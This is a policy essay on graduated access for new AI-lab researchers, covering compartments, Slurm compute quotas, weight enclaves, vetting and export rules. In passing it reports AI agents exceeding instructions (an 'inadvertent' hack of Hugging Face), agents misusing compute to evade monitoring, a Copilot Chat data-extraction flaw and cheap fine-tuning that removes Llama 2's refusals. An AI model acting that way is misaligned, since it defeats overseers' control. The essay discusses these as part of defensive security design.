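A new theorist is in much the same position as Dr. Chen. At ISL1, a theory-only stage would not prevent theft, because anyone with a login could read the recipe. ISL2 relies on managers' discretion. ISL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders and the first with formal compartments, so an organisation that worries about theft should reach roughly that level before relying on a theory-only stage. It could then admit the newcomer to one compartment or none, and record whatever crosses the boundary.

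Compartments answer the objection well, but they limit what the theorist can do. A theorist can't improve a training recipe without seeing it, so the organisation must either show it to someone it hasn't finished checking or give that person a less sensitive problem. The less sensitive problem is better for most newcomers, much as national laboratories give unclassified work to people waiting for a clearance. Colleagues can judge a newcomer's reasoning about risk just as well when the work is based on published research.

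### Mathematics that needs a lock

Some theoretical findings are dangerous in themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so an attacker who learned the details could exploit them without the models.

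The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They still restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and tightened security around their most capable models. A mathematician in a theory-only role would be a natural choice to check such a result, and could read it on the first day under a rule that limited only compute.

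Not all such work should be kept secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two other cryptographic methods, HAWK (a proposed digital signature scheme) and a weakened version of AES (the most widely used cipher of its type). Neither attack affected any system in use, and the company published them. Both sets of findings were theoretical, and the need for secrecy depended on the harm an attacker could do with them.

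Access should therefore depend on the content of a finding, not on whether the work counts as theory. As Soares pointed out, that content can be hard to predict. Before starting, a theorist in such a field needs to know whom to tell about a dangerous result, and to keep it out of shared folders until that person decides what to do. The research can continue even if only a small group has access. The December statement endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

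### Compute for rent

A company controls its own machines, but a researcher can rent others from a cloud provider. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting eight chips for a week would cost about $4,000, which a well-paid researcher could afford. The researcher could then experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods for improving a finished model are often cheap and simple enough for an individual to apply to a public one. A newcomer could read about such a method at work and try it at home.

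An experiment that a new researcher runs outside the company could not touch the company's weights or damage its training runs, so the theory-only stage would still prevent the worst outcomes. But nobody at the company would supervise the experiment, and the researcher might put confidential methods on somebody else's servers. A strict theory-only rule could even make such experiments more common, because a researcher who would have run a small supervised test at work may get impatient and run it elsewhere. If Gladstone AI's account of laptop experiments is right, some laboratory staff were already working unsupervised without any such rule.

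The usual reply is to deal with outside compute in the employment contract, which can forbid job-related experiments on outside machines and require the newcomer to declare side projects and cloud accounts. A term this broad would also cover harmless hobbies, so there should be a quick way to get permission.

An employer can't see into a private cloud account, and a spy would sign the contract anyway. The contract term is useful mainly with honest people, because it tells them exactly what is prohibited. It also lets the company act on a breach without having to prove theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly treat non-disclosure agreements as a supplement to technical controls. At ISL3, they would also ban personal devices from AI research and restrict copying and screen capture. Those measures make it harder to take code home, but they don't prevent someone from remembering a simple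 idea.

### Theorists who work with AI models

A theory-only rule is easiest to apply to someone who works with paper and a whiteboard, but fewer theorists now work that way. Anthropic's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find July's attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES. The model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Such work uses compute, so a theorist with unlimited use of a strong model may consume more of it than a colleague who trains small models.

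AI agents pose a bigger difficulty because they can write and run code, so an agent can carry out an experiment that its user isn't allowed to run. It may also go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's models did in July when they "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even a plain chat window lets anyone with access to an unreleased model test, without approval, whether the model will help with something dangerous.

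Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole code base may also undermine compartmentalisation by revealing restricted methods to people who could not open the files themselves. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and secret keys from private repositories.

One workable compromise is to let the newcomer use a model that the company has already released, without tools for running programs or reaching the network. The model could search only the documents that the newcomer is allowed to open. The company would log the conversations and cap total use.

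This would make some theoretical work slower to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts the two July attacks by how easy they are to verify. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can verify it by running the code. A theorist who cannot execute code would have to ask a colleague to do it. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but a human expert often still has to check that the theorem states the intended claim. A newcomer in a theory-only role could do that checking, which is likely to become more valuable as models produce more proofs.

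A newcomer whose supervisor reads every question in the logs will probably ask fewer foolish ones, which is a drawback because people often learn by asking foolish questions. Soares reported something similar at MIRI, where researchers tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and brainstormed more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave. This evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, but it is plausible. Letting only the security staff read the logs, and only when they have a reason, would help.

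### Good behaviour without compute

Good behaviour during three months without compute is weak evidence of how a researcher will use it later, because someone who plans to cause harm has a strong reason to behave well until they get access. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one new researcher in 200 means harm, and that 90% of those people finish the stage without a warning sign, compared with 98% of everyone else. The chance that a researcher who finishes without a warning sign means harm would then be 0.46%, down only slightly from 0.50%.

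Carelessness is easier to notice. Suppose that one newcomer in ten is careless, and that half of the careless newcomers and 90% of the careful ones finish the theory-only stage without a warning sign. A clean record then lowers the chance that a newcomer is careless from 10% to about 6%. This is useful if people who are careful in written work are also careful when running experiments. They may not be, because writing a plan doesn't involve a deadline in an hour or an expensive run that is failing.

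Organisations should treat the end of the theory stage as permission to start small supervised experiments, not as proof of trustworthiness. Supervisors can then observe the newcomer under conditions closer to those that matter. This is also a reason to keep the theory stage short, since they learn less from each extra month of theory than from a month of supervised experiments.

The stage can reveal more about how newcomers handle information, because they have access to plenty of it. At ISL3, monitoring would detect someone who kept requesting material from unrelated compartments. A spy might do this, but so might a curious scientist, and laboratories hire partly for curiosity. ISL4 adds "canary traps", which are secret documents altered slightly so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Laboratories would need to use these carefully with theorists, who might spend weeks trying to explain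 a training recipe that the security team had changed.

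## How compute is granted and limited in later stages

A researcher who leaves the theory-only stage can begin to submit jobs, and the organisation must decide which jobs to allow and how large they may be. No AI laboratory has published its procedure for approving a junior researcher's experiments, so the procedure described here is a design based on published security controls and cluster software documentation. The examples use Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler developed mainly by the company SchedMD. A scheduler receives everyone's jobs and assigns them to machines.

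### One experiment from request to result

Suppose a researcher in the second stage wants to find out whether removing some chemistry texts from the training data stops a small language model from learning how to make poisons. The researcher plans to train six models, three on the filtered data and three on all of it, because chance affects every training run, so comparing a single pair could mislead. Each model has a billion parameters (weights) and trains on 20 billion tokens.

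The researcher can estimate how much compute the work needs before requesting it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so each model needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI work, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run job might reach 40% of that. At that rate, one model takes about 83 chip-hours, and all six take about 500.

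The written request gives these figures along with the hypothesis and the conditions for stopping early. It also answers some questions about risk:

- Does the experiment start from an existing model, and may the researcher already open its weights?
- Would the data, the trained models or the results be dangerous if somebody copied them?
- Can the job reach the internet or start other jobs?
- Will an AI agent write or launch any of the code?
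- Who will delete the trained models, and when?

The question about copying matters most here because three of the models will have been trained on the unfiltered chemistry. At a billion parameters, they would probably be less help to a poisoner than a search engine, so the supervisor could approve the request alone. The same experiment on a frontier model should also go to someone responsible for security. Who has to approve a request should depend more on the answers to these questions than on the number of chip-hours, because some of the riskiest experiments use little compute.

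Once the supervisor agrees, the system creates a project code with an expiry date and an allowance of perhaps 600 chip-hours. The researcher submits six 11-hour jobs that use eight chips each, which leaves room for a crash or two. The scheduler checks the researcher's identity, the project code, the size of each job and the remaining allowance, and starts the jobs when machines are free.

This identity check has the clearest published support of any part of the procedure. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that only authorised users be able to start or modify model training, and lists the measure under both on-premises computers and staff. RAND ties the permission to a person's role, so a graduated system could use the same mechanism by making each stage a role.

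While the jobs run, the system records who submitted them, which version of the code they used, how many chips they occupied and for how long. RAND recommends storing logs in a form that nobody can change, because a saboteur with administrator rights could otherwise edit them. At the end, the supervisor compares the log with the request. If both show 480 chip-hours and six models, the review takes a few minutes. A seventh model needs an explanation, which will usually be mundane.

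The weak point in this procedure is that the scheduler has no information about what the chips are computing. An approved training run and a job that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model can both appear as requests for eight chips for 11 hours. The organisation can reduce this risk by having the system launch only the version of the code that the supervisor read. But researchers change their code many times a day, too often for a supervisor to check every change carefully. In the second stage, a sensible compromise would let the researcher fix bugs and adjust settings freely, but require new approval for different data, different starting weights or a different training goal. In the third stage, the system could record each version and a colleague could inspect a sample afterwards.

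### What the scheduler can enforce

According to Slurm's configuration manual, administrators can set it to refuse any new job without a matching "association", a record that links a user to an account and to its limits. A newcomer in a theory-only role would have no association. Administrators would create one, with low limits, when the newcomer moved to the second stage.

Those limits can cover the number of chips in a job, the number a person uses at once, the number of jobs in the queue, and the total chip-time an account uses. Slurm counts total chip-time in minutes, so an allowance of 600 chip-hours becomes 36,000 chip-minutes. An optional setting called "safe" makes Slurm start a job only if the job can finish within the remaining allowance. Without it, a job can start with an hour of allowance left and run out partway through, wasting the chip-time already used.

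In Slurm, a strict personal cap on a newcomer can have no effect on the busiest part of the cluster, because other limits may take precedence. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* sets out a hierarchy that normally starts with the rules of a partition (a group of machines) and of the job's service class, then moves to the limits on the individual user. Where several levels define the same limit, Slurm uses the first one it meets. In SchedMD's example, the partition's rules allow 20 running jobs and the user's own record allows four, so by the stated order the user gets 20. Administrators can check for this problem by logging in as a test user with a newcomer's permissions and trying to exceed each limit.

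Datasets need a different tool because Slurm limits processors, memory, machines and jobs but does not directly manage storage or disk quotas (Huawei Cloud, *Quota Management*, 2025). The storage system's permissions determine which data a person may read, and these can stop matching the person's compute limits. Someone newly allowed to run larger jobs may still lack the data they need. More worryingly, someone who has left a project may keep its data for months because an administrator closed only their compute account. Updating both systems' permissions every night from a single register of people and projects would prevent most of these problems.

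An interactive session is harder to control than a submitted job. Many researchers work in notebooks, where they hold a chip for hours and type commands as they think of them. The scheduler can limit the session's length, but nobody approves the commands beforehand. This is a reasonable risk for small models and harmless data.

### One total for a person and their agents

A limit on each job does little to restrict a person's total use unless the organisation also limits each person. In a request to SchedMD's support desk, Pappas (2021) asked how to cap each job at 24 GPUs, each user at 24 in use at once, and each user's queued requests at 48. With only the per-job cap, a user could submit ten jobs of 24 and occupy 240 GPUs without breaking any rule. Slurm ties an association to an account as well as a user, so someone who belongs to three projects may have three allowances, which someone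 has to add up to find that person's total.

AI agents make it urgent to add up all the compute a researcher uses. A researcher may have 20 agents writing code and launching experiments overnight. If each agent had its own quota of 5,760 chip-hours a month, enough to run eight chips continuously for 30 days, the researcher would control 115,200 chip-hours a month. If the agents all used the researcher's own login, the total would be right but the log wouldn't show which agent had done what. It is better to give each agent a separate login under a single account for the researcher, and to cap that account's total use.

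Even then, the scheduler does not count much of the compute that agents use. Agents send requests to a model that the company already runs as a shared service, and these requests never enter the job queue. A quota that covers only training jobs would therefore exclude them. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use. If a team's agents processed 10 billion tokens in a month with a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, they would use 2 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of what eight H100s can do in that month.

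Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, treat control of compute as a safety problem as well as an accounting one. Their recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policy. They want developers to have tools that detect an AI agent seriously misusing compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run or using large amounts of inference (the running of a finished model) to find ways around the company's monitoring. The measures they list include limits on the compute available to each experiment. They also want developers to have a plan for restricting suspicious agents and, if necessary, shutting them down.

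The proposed deadline for having the tools in place is when agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. Under the proposal, a laboratory reaches this point when losing its agents would hurt productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of them may have reached it already.

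An agent can try hundreds of small jobs in a night, each below the size that triggers a review, whereas a human who misuses a quota usually has to find the loophole alone, in spare moments. Clymer and colleagues therefore say that controls must withstand agents that deliberately try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents can be trusted. For a quota, this means the agent must not be able to edit its own limits, create new logins or approve requests. An AI reviewer could help sort requests by risk, but its approval should not replace the second person's in two-person approval.

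No supervisor can read everything that 20 agents write. For such experiments, Thiergart and colleagues propose confined environments: separate physical or virtual machines with few privileges, where an agent's code may run without full human review. Their draft SL5 standard has no measures specific to misaligned AI yet, but they note that such measures would overlap heavily with its defences against hostile states.

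Outsiders may get a better view of how companies handle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how well staff oversee agents' actions and how a company divides its compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic also plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these numbers. Because the measures cover the company as a whole, outsiders could not use them to tell whether a particular researcher's agents had exceeded an allowance.

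### What a month on eight chips can buy

For example, a third-stage quota of eight H100s for 30 days would yield about 8 × 10²¹ operations if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. Together they would perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 2.6 million seconds.

A common yardstick for a frontier model is 10²⁶ training operations. That is about 12,000 times the monthly allowance, so with today's methods the researcher would need about a thousand years to train such a model in secret on this quota.

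Training methods will improve, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and compared each model's position with the compute used to train it. Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold every year. 10²⁶ operations is 12,000 times the monthly quota, so at that rate the quota will be able to do what 10²⁶ operations do today after about 5.2 years (log 12,000 / log 6).

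Even that may be too long, because many frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, often considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more.

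Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion for regulators. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish on where legal thresholds should lie. Since June, the company has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the starting point it previously supported. If 10²⁵ is the better threshold to measure against, the quota is only about 1,200 times too small to reach it.

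| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match 10²⁶ operations today | Years to match 10²⁵ operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 times | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 times | 2.4 | 1.8 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on the slowest rate in the table, which is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods. The range for their main estimate runs from no improvement, in which case the gap would never close, to fiftyfold.

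If twelve colleagues combined their allowances for a month, or one of them spread a single training run over a year, the date would come about 17 months sooner at the sixfold rate. A monthly cap should therefore come with a check on runs that continue from one month to the next.

### How far to trust the five years

The evidence for the sixfold figure is thin. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, Ho and colleagues needed families of models trained the same way at different sizes. They had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implied a yearly gain of about twenty times, and the other two implied four or five times. The researchers were suspicious of the high estimate but had no strong reason to drop it.

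They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses how many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with 8 × 10²¹ operations would get a small part of such a gain, and the gap would take longer than five years to close.

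There are also reasons to think the opposite. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model. A researcher inside a laboratory may have daily access to a stronger model, and distillation could take much less compute than training from scratch. The researcher may also know methods that the company hasn't published. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

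The calculation also compares the quota with today's models. By the time eight chips can match them, the best models will be far ahead, and defences against today's abilities may have improved. Whether the quota still matters will depend on how much harm a model as capable as today's could do in five years.

An organisation could try to keep the gap constant by shrinking the quota as methods improve. At the sixfold rate, an allowance of 5,760 chip-hours would have to fall to 160 within two years, less than a third of what the six small chemistry models need. Few researchers could work under such a limit, so the organisation will have to rely more on what an experiment is for and what the resulting model can do.

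A quota does not greatly hinder the discovery of better methods either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 training improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used in their open models, and estimated the compute used to develop each. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the monthly allowance would be enough to run them 200 times.

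Barnett's catalogue shows why an organisation may want to limit both total operations and the number of chips in use at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A cap of eight chips would therefore have blocked work that a cap on operations would have allowed.

These estimates leave out failed experiments and the larger tests that often follow a first success, so the research used more compute than they show. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used also rose about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A fixed quota would then restrict honest research more each year and do less to prevent someone from training a dangerous model.

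### A separate gate for the weights

This arithmetic hardly applies to anyone who already has a capable model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that lends computing power to outside researchers, supported a study in which Gade, Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. With a few hundred dollars, they reduced its refusals to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $300 buys 100 chip-hours, less than 2% of the monthly quota.

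A compute quota low enough to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards would also stop almost every legitimate experiment. Organisations therefore have to decide who can access a sensitive model's weights separately from who can use compute.

The most detailed public design for such a gate is the SL5 draft's system of weight enclaves, each of which must fit inside a single building. A researcher in the fourth stage who wanted to fine-tune a frontier model would write the code outside the enclave and try it on a less sensitive model. The code would then go through testing, and the organisation would sign it cryptographically, so that any later change to the code would invalidate the signature. The chips in the enclave would check each signature and run only code with a valid one.

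Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so even a researcher with years of good service could not open a notebook with access to the weights and explore. This removes the freedom that makes notebooks risky, but it makes work harder for people who study the inner workings of models, because they often don't know what they are looking for until they see it.

Approved programs can still be dangerous in combination. Two operations may each be harmless but leak data when run in a particular order. The draft suggests that the chips' built-in software could permit only approved sequences, or that organisations could restrict work to larger blocks of code that they have checked as a whole. It lists the feasibility of both as an open question.

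Two-person approval covers the decisions that software can't make. The draft leaves each organisation to define which commands need it, but emphasises operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For work on weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The system should enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because private companies can't vet people as deeply as governments can. Two people can still conspire, so the American government standard that the draft builds on suggests rotating the duty.

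If all of these measures fail, a physical limit on outgoing data remains. At one megabit a second, for example, a link would take about six months to move a two-terabyte model but could still carry about 10 gigabytes of results a day. The draft doesn't set a speed, and the method works only while models are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. It also protects only against theft. Signed code and a second person's consent have to guard against misuse inside the enclave, which doesn't require moving the model.

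A small organisation can't build an enclave, but it can adopt the same separation cheaply. It can keep sensitive weights in storage that no ordinary job can read, run approved fine-tuning under a special account, and require two people to authorise each job from that account. Although a determined state would get past these controls, they would probably stop a hasty colleague, or a resentful one acting alone.

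### How public facilities share out compute

Public research computing programmes have rationed machines among strangers for decades, but they mostly grade projects rather than extend trust to people by degrees.

ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, allocates time on American academic supercomputers. It has offered four sizes of allocation, named Explore, Discover, Accelerate and Maximize. A small project needs little more than a short description, while the largest requests go through a full scientific review. A research group can begin with a small allocation and apply for a bigger one when it has results, so its access can grow in stages. The reviewers judge whether the science justifies the machine time and whether the group can use it efficiently, but they don't assess whether a member of the group might misuse a model.

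The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as an American pilot in 2024, also matches computing power to research proposals. It included a separate strand for sensitive data, so access depended on the risk of the material as well as scientific merit. Britain's national resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, has awarded computing time through competitive calls and through shorter routes for smaller requests.

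The CAIS cluster is the most focused on AI safety and has the most restrictive entry rules. CAIS offers its 256 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, free for research on the safety of machine learning. By 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. CAIS was in effect relying on Schmidt Sciences' judgement of the applicant. A funder checks whether a proposal is good and the researcher competent, which is useful evidence about a person but far from a security check.

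None of these schemes appears to expand a person's permissions based on how responsibly staff have seen them behave. The nearest equivalents are limits on who may lead a project and reviews of what a group achieved with its previous allocation. That makes sense for facilities that worry mainly about wasted machine time. An AI laboratory could also use short forms for small requests and ask for results before granting more compute, but it would have to add its own assessment of the person.

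## What is checked about the individual

Checks on an individual can range from looking at a passport to holding a series of interviews with former colleagues. Deeper checks cost more, are more intrusive, and tend to produce evidence that is harder to interpret. For example, it is harder to judge whether a business partner abroad matters than whether a passport is genuine.

### From the passport to the interview

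The first checks establish whether the applicant is a real person with the history they claim. The British government's baseline standard for its own staff covers identity, employment history, the right to work and criminal record, according to Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*. A private employer can make much the same checks. Researchers are easier to check than most applicants because they leave a public trail of papers, theses and co-authors. A ten-minute video call with a former supervisor would expose most impostors, provided the employer finds the supervisor through the university and not through the CV.

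References are less reliable. Applicants choose their own referees, and many American companies confirm only job titles and dates for fear of a lawsuit. Academic referees write more, but mostly about talent. An employer deciding on compute access needs to know more specific things, such as whether the applicant used a cluster only for approved work and reported their own mistakes.

The next check is a search of government lists. The US Treasury publishes the names of people and organisations under sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive certain American goods and technology. Searching the lists takes minutes, but common names and inconsistent spellings in the Latin alphabet produce many false matches. The Entity List includes some Chinese universities. A degree from one of them does not bar a candidate from employment,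 but it is a reason to ask about current ties.

Employers check foreign contacts and finances to find ways someone could pressure or pay a researcher. They might ask about regular travel, contact with foreign officials, outside income and debts. An undeclared consultancy would matter at any salary, even in a field where some people earn millions and debt may seem an unlikely problem.

An investigator interviews the applicant, going through their answers and asking about gaps, and then compares the answers with what former colleagues remember. Continuous vetting repeats some of the record checks after the person has started work.

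The order of the checks matters as well as their depth. US government vetting has up to six steps, according to RAND's guide. It starts with a conditional job offer, then a questionnaire and, if required, fingerprints, then an initial screening. An AI company could sensibly use the same order, saving the expensive and intrusive checks for people it already wants to hire.

### Matching the checks to the stages

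Two published schemes grade these checks for AI companies. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to each job's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel (Just Security, July 2026), proposes three tiers and argues that the depth of vetting should depend on the harm a person's access could cause. Neither scheme has stages for compute, so they match the four-stage ladder only approximately.

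| Stage | Checks to finish first | Nearest level in the SL5 draft | Nearest tier in Khawam and Schnabel's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory only | Identity, right to work, work history, references, government lists | SenL-1 | Immigration status and list screening |
| Small supervised compute | Criminal record, outside jobs | SenL-2 | Immigration status and list screening |
| Independent compute under a quota | Foreign contacts and, where lawful, finances | SenL-3 | Review of foreign contacts, for anyone who queries unreleased models or tests them for dangerous abilities |
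| Frontier weights and large runs | Interviews with the person and with referees, continuous vetting | SenL-4, or SenL-5 for custodians of the weights | Detailed questionnaire, government-style assessment, continuous vetting |

Staff at higher levels also accept more obligations. In the SL5 draft, people at the two lowest levels sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. Staff at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

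The first row of the table applies to a theorist who reads only public or mildly sensitive material. Someone who will see secret training methods in the first week needs the checks in the third or fourth row.

The two schemes differ in how much information they require from ordinary staff. Thiergart and colleagues want people at every level to complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for US security clearance applicants. Khawam and Schnabel would only ask most employees for their status and run a list search. The lighter approach seems better for the early stages, because a company that collects everyone's debts, relatives and travel creates a file that a foreign intelligence service would like to have. Hackers have stolen similar records from the US government, whose personnel office disclosed in 2015 that they had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

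Both schemes attach the level to the job, as the American government does. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sorts national security positions into three levels by the damage their holders could do. Under such a system, a new hire who passes the deepest checks can start at the top level on the first day. Graduated access also requires a period of observed work.

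### When nationality decides access

An American laboratory must also check each employee's citizenship and immigration status. Under the Export Administration Regulations, giving a foreign person controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. A company that needs a licence to send a file to China may therefore also need one to show it to a Chinese citizen in its American office. Immigration status matters because permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

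Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to comply with this rule. These plans set out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the rules, looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

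AI makes these plans harder to write because a model can produce controlled information that was not stored in any file. For example, an employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled information in the model's answer. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that laboratories log the inputs and outputs of their internal models, since a record of opened files would not include such answers.

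When a role does need a licence, the company applies for one person at a time and submits a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Until they decide, an employee who has already been hired must work on something that isn't controlled. This is the closest American law comes to a compulsory first stage, though the restriction is based on nationality rather than inexperience.

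The outcome also varies by country. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a stricter set of rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory can't always know beforehand which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. Khawam and Schnabel propose keeping the affected employees out of work designed to elicit weapons information, while leaving their general access to models unchanged.

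They would decide everything else by the researcher's contacts and conduct. They borrow the idea of "substantive contacts" from a provision of the arms regulations under which nationality alone does not rule out access. Regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties count as signs of risk. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, although a researcher whose parents live in one of those countries will have more such contacts than one whose parents live in the United States.

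A government order can suddenly make nationality override an organisation's own vetting. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to export or transfer two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users. Its less powerful models stayed available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models, and it could issue a similar order about another company's model at any time.

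Better vetting of staff could make a future order less disruptive inside a laboratory, although it would not have kept Anthropic's customers connected. A company that records each employee's export status and grants access to each model by role could remove the affected people's access within hours while everyone else kept working. It could also show officials what it already knew about the people they were worried about.

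### Help from Washington

A private company can't search intelligence files, which limits what its deepest checks can find. A government database might show that an applicant's former client was a front for an intelligence service, while a commercial investigator would probably find only a website and a registered address. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but leave open whether any private system could stop the most capable states.

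President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the effort is voluntary. The memorandum doesn't specify which records officials would search or what they would tell the employer.

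Laboratories have some reason to hesitate before giving the government a list of their foreign researchers, even in order to keep them, because a later official might use it to exclude them. According to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

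The White House returned to the subject on 29 September with an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) presents both as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six firms signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could count staff vetting among its internal controls, but a voluntary accord cannot give it access to intelligence files or suspend a state's employment law, so June's memorandum remains more useful for vetting.

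Security specialists disagree about how urgent personnel vetting is. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national programme. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among its priority areas, but participants did not score it among the ten most important. A framework for the permissions of AI agents came third.

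### What an employer may ask

Most leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, which regulates background checks closely. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that buys an "investigative consumer report" from an outside firm to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and obtain the applicant's written permission. The applicant may also ask for a copy of the report.

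Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An investigator who suspects that an applicant works for a foreign service doesn't want to send that applicant the evidence. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. They also propose that Congress override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of AI jobs.

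Their proposal would protect investigators' sources, but it would also remove the applicant's best chance to correct a mistake. A false match with a namesake on a sanctions list is easy to clear up if the applicant sees it. If the company receives only a "no", neither the applicant nor the company can tell that the investigator had the wrong person. An independent reviewer with access to the full file could reduce this problem, as appeals do for government clearances.

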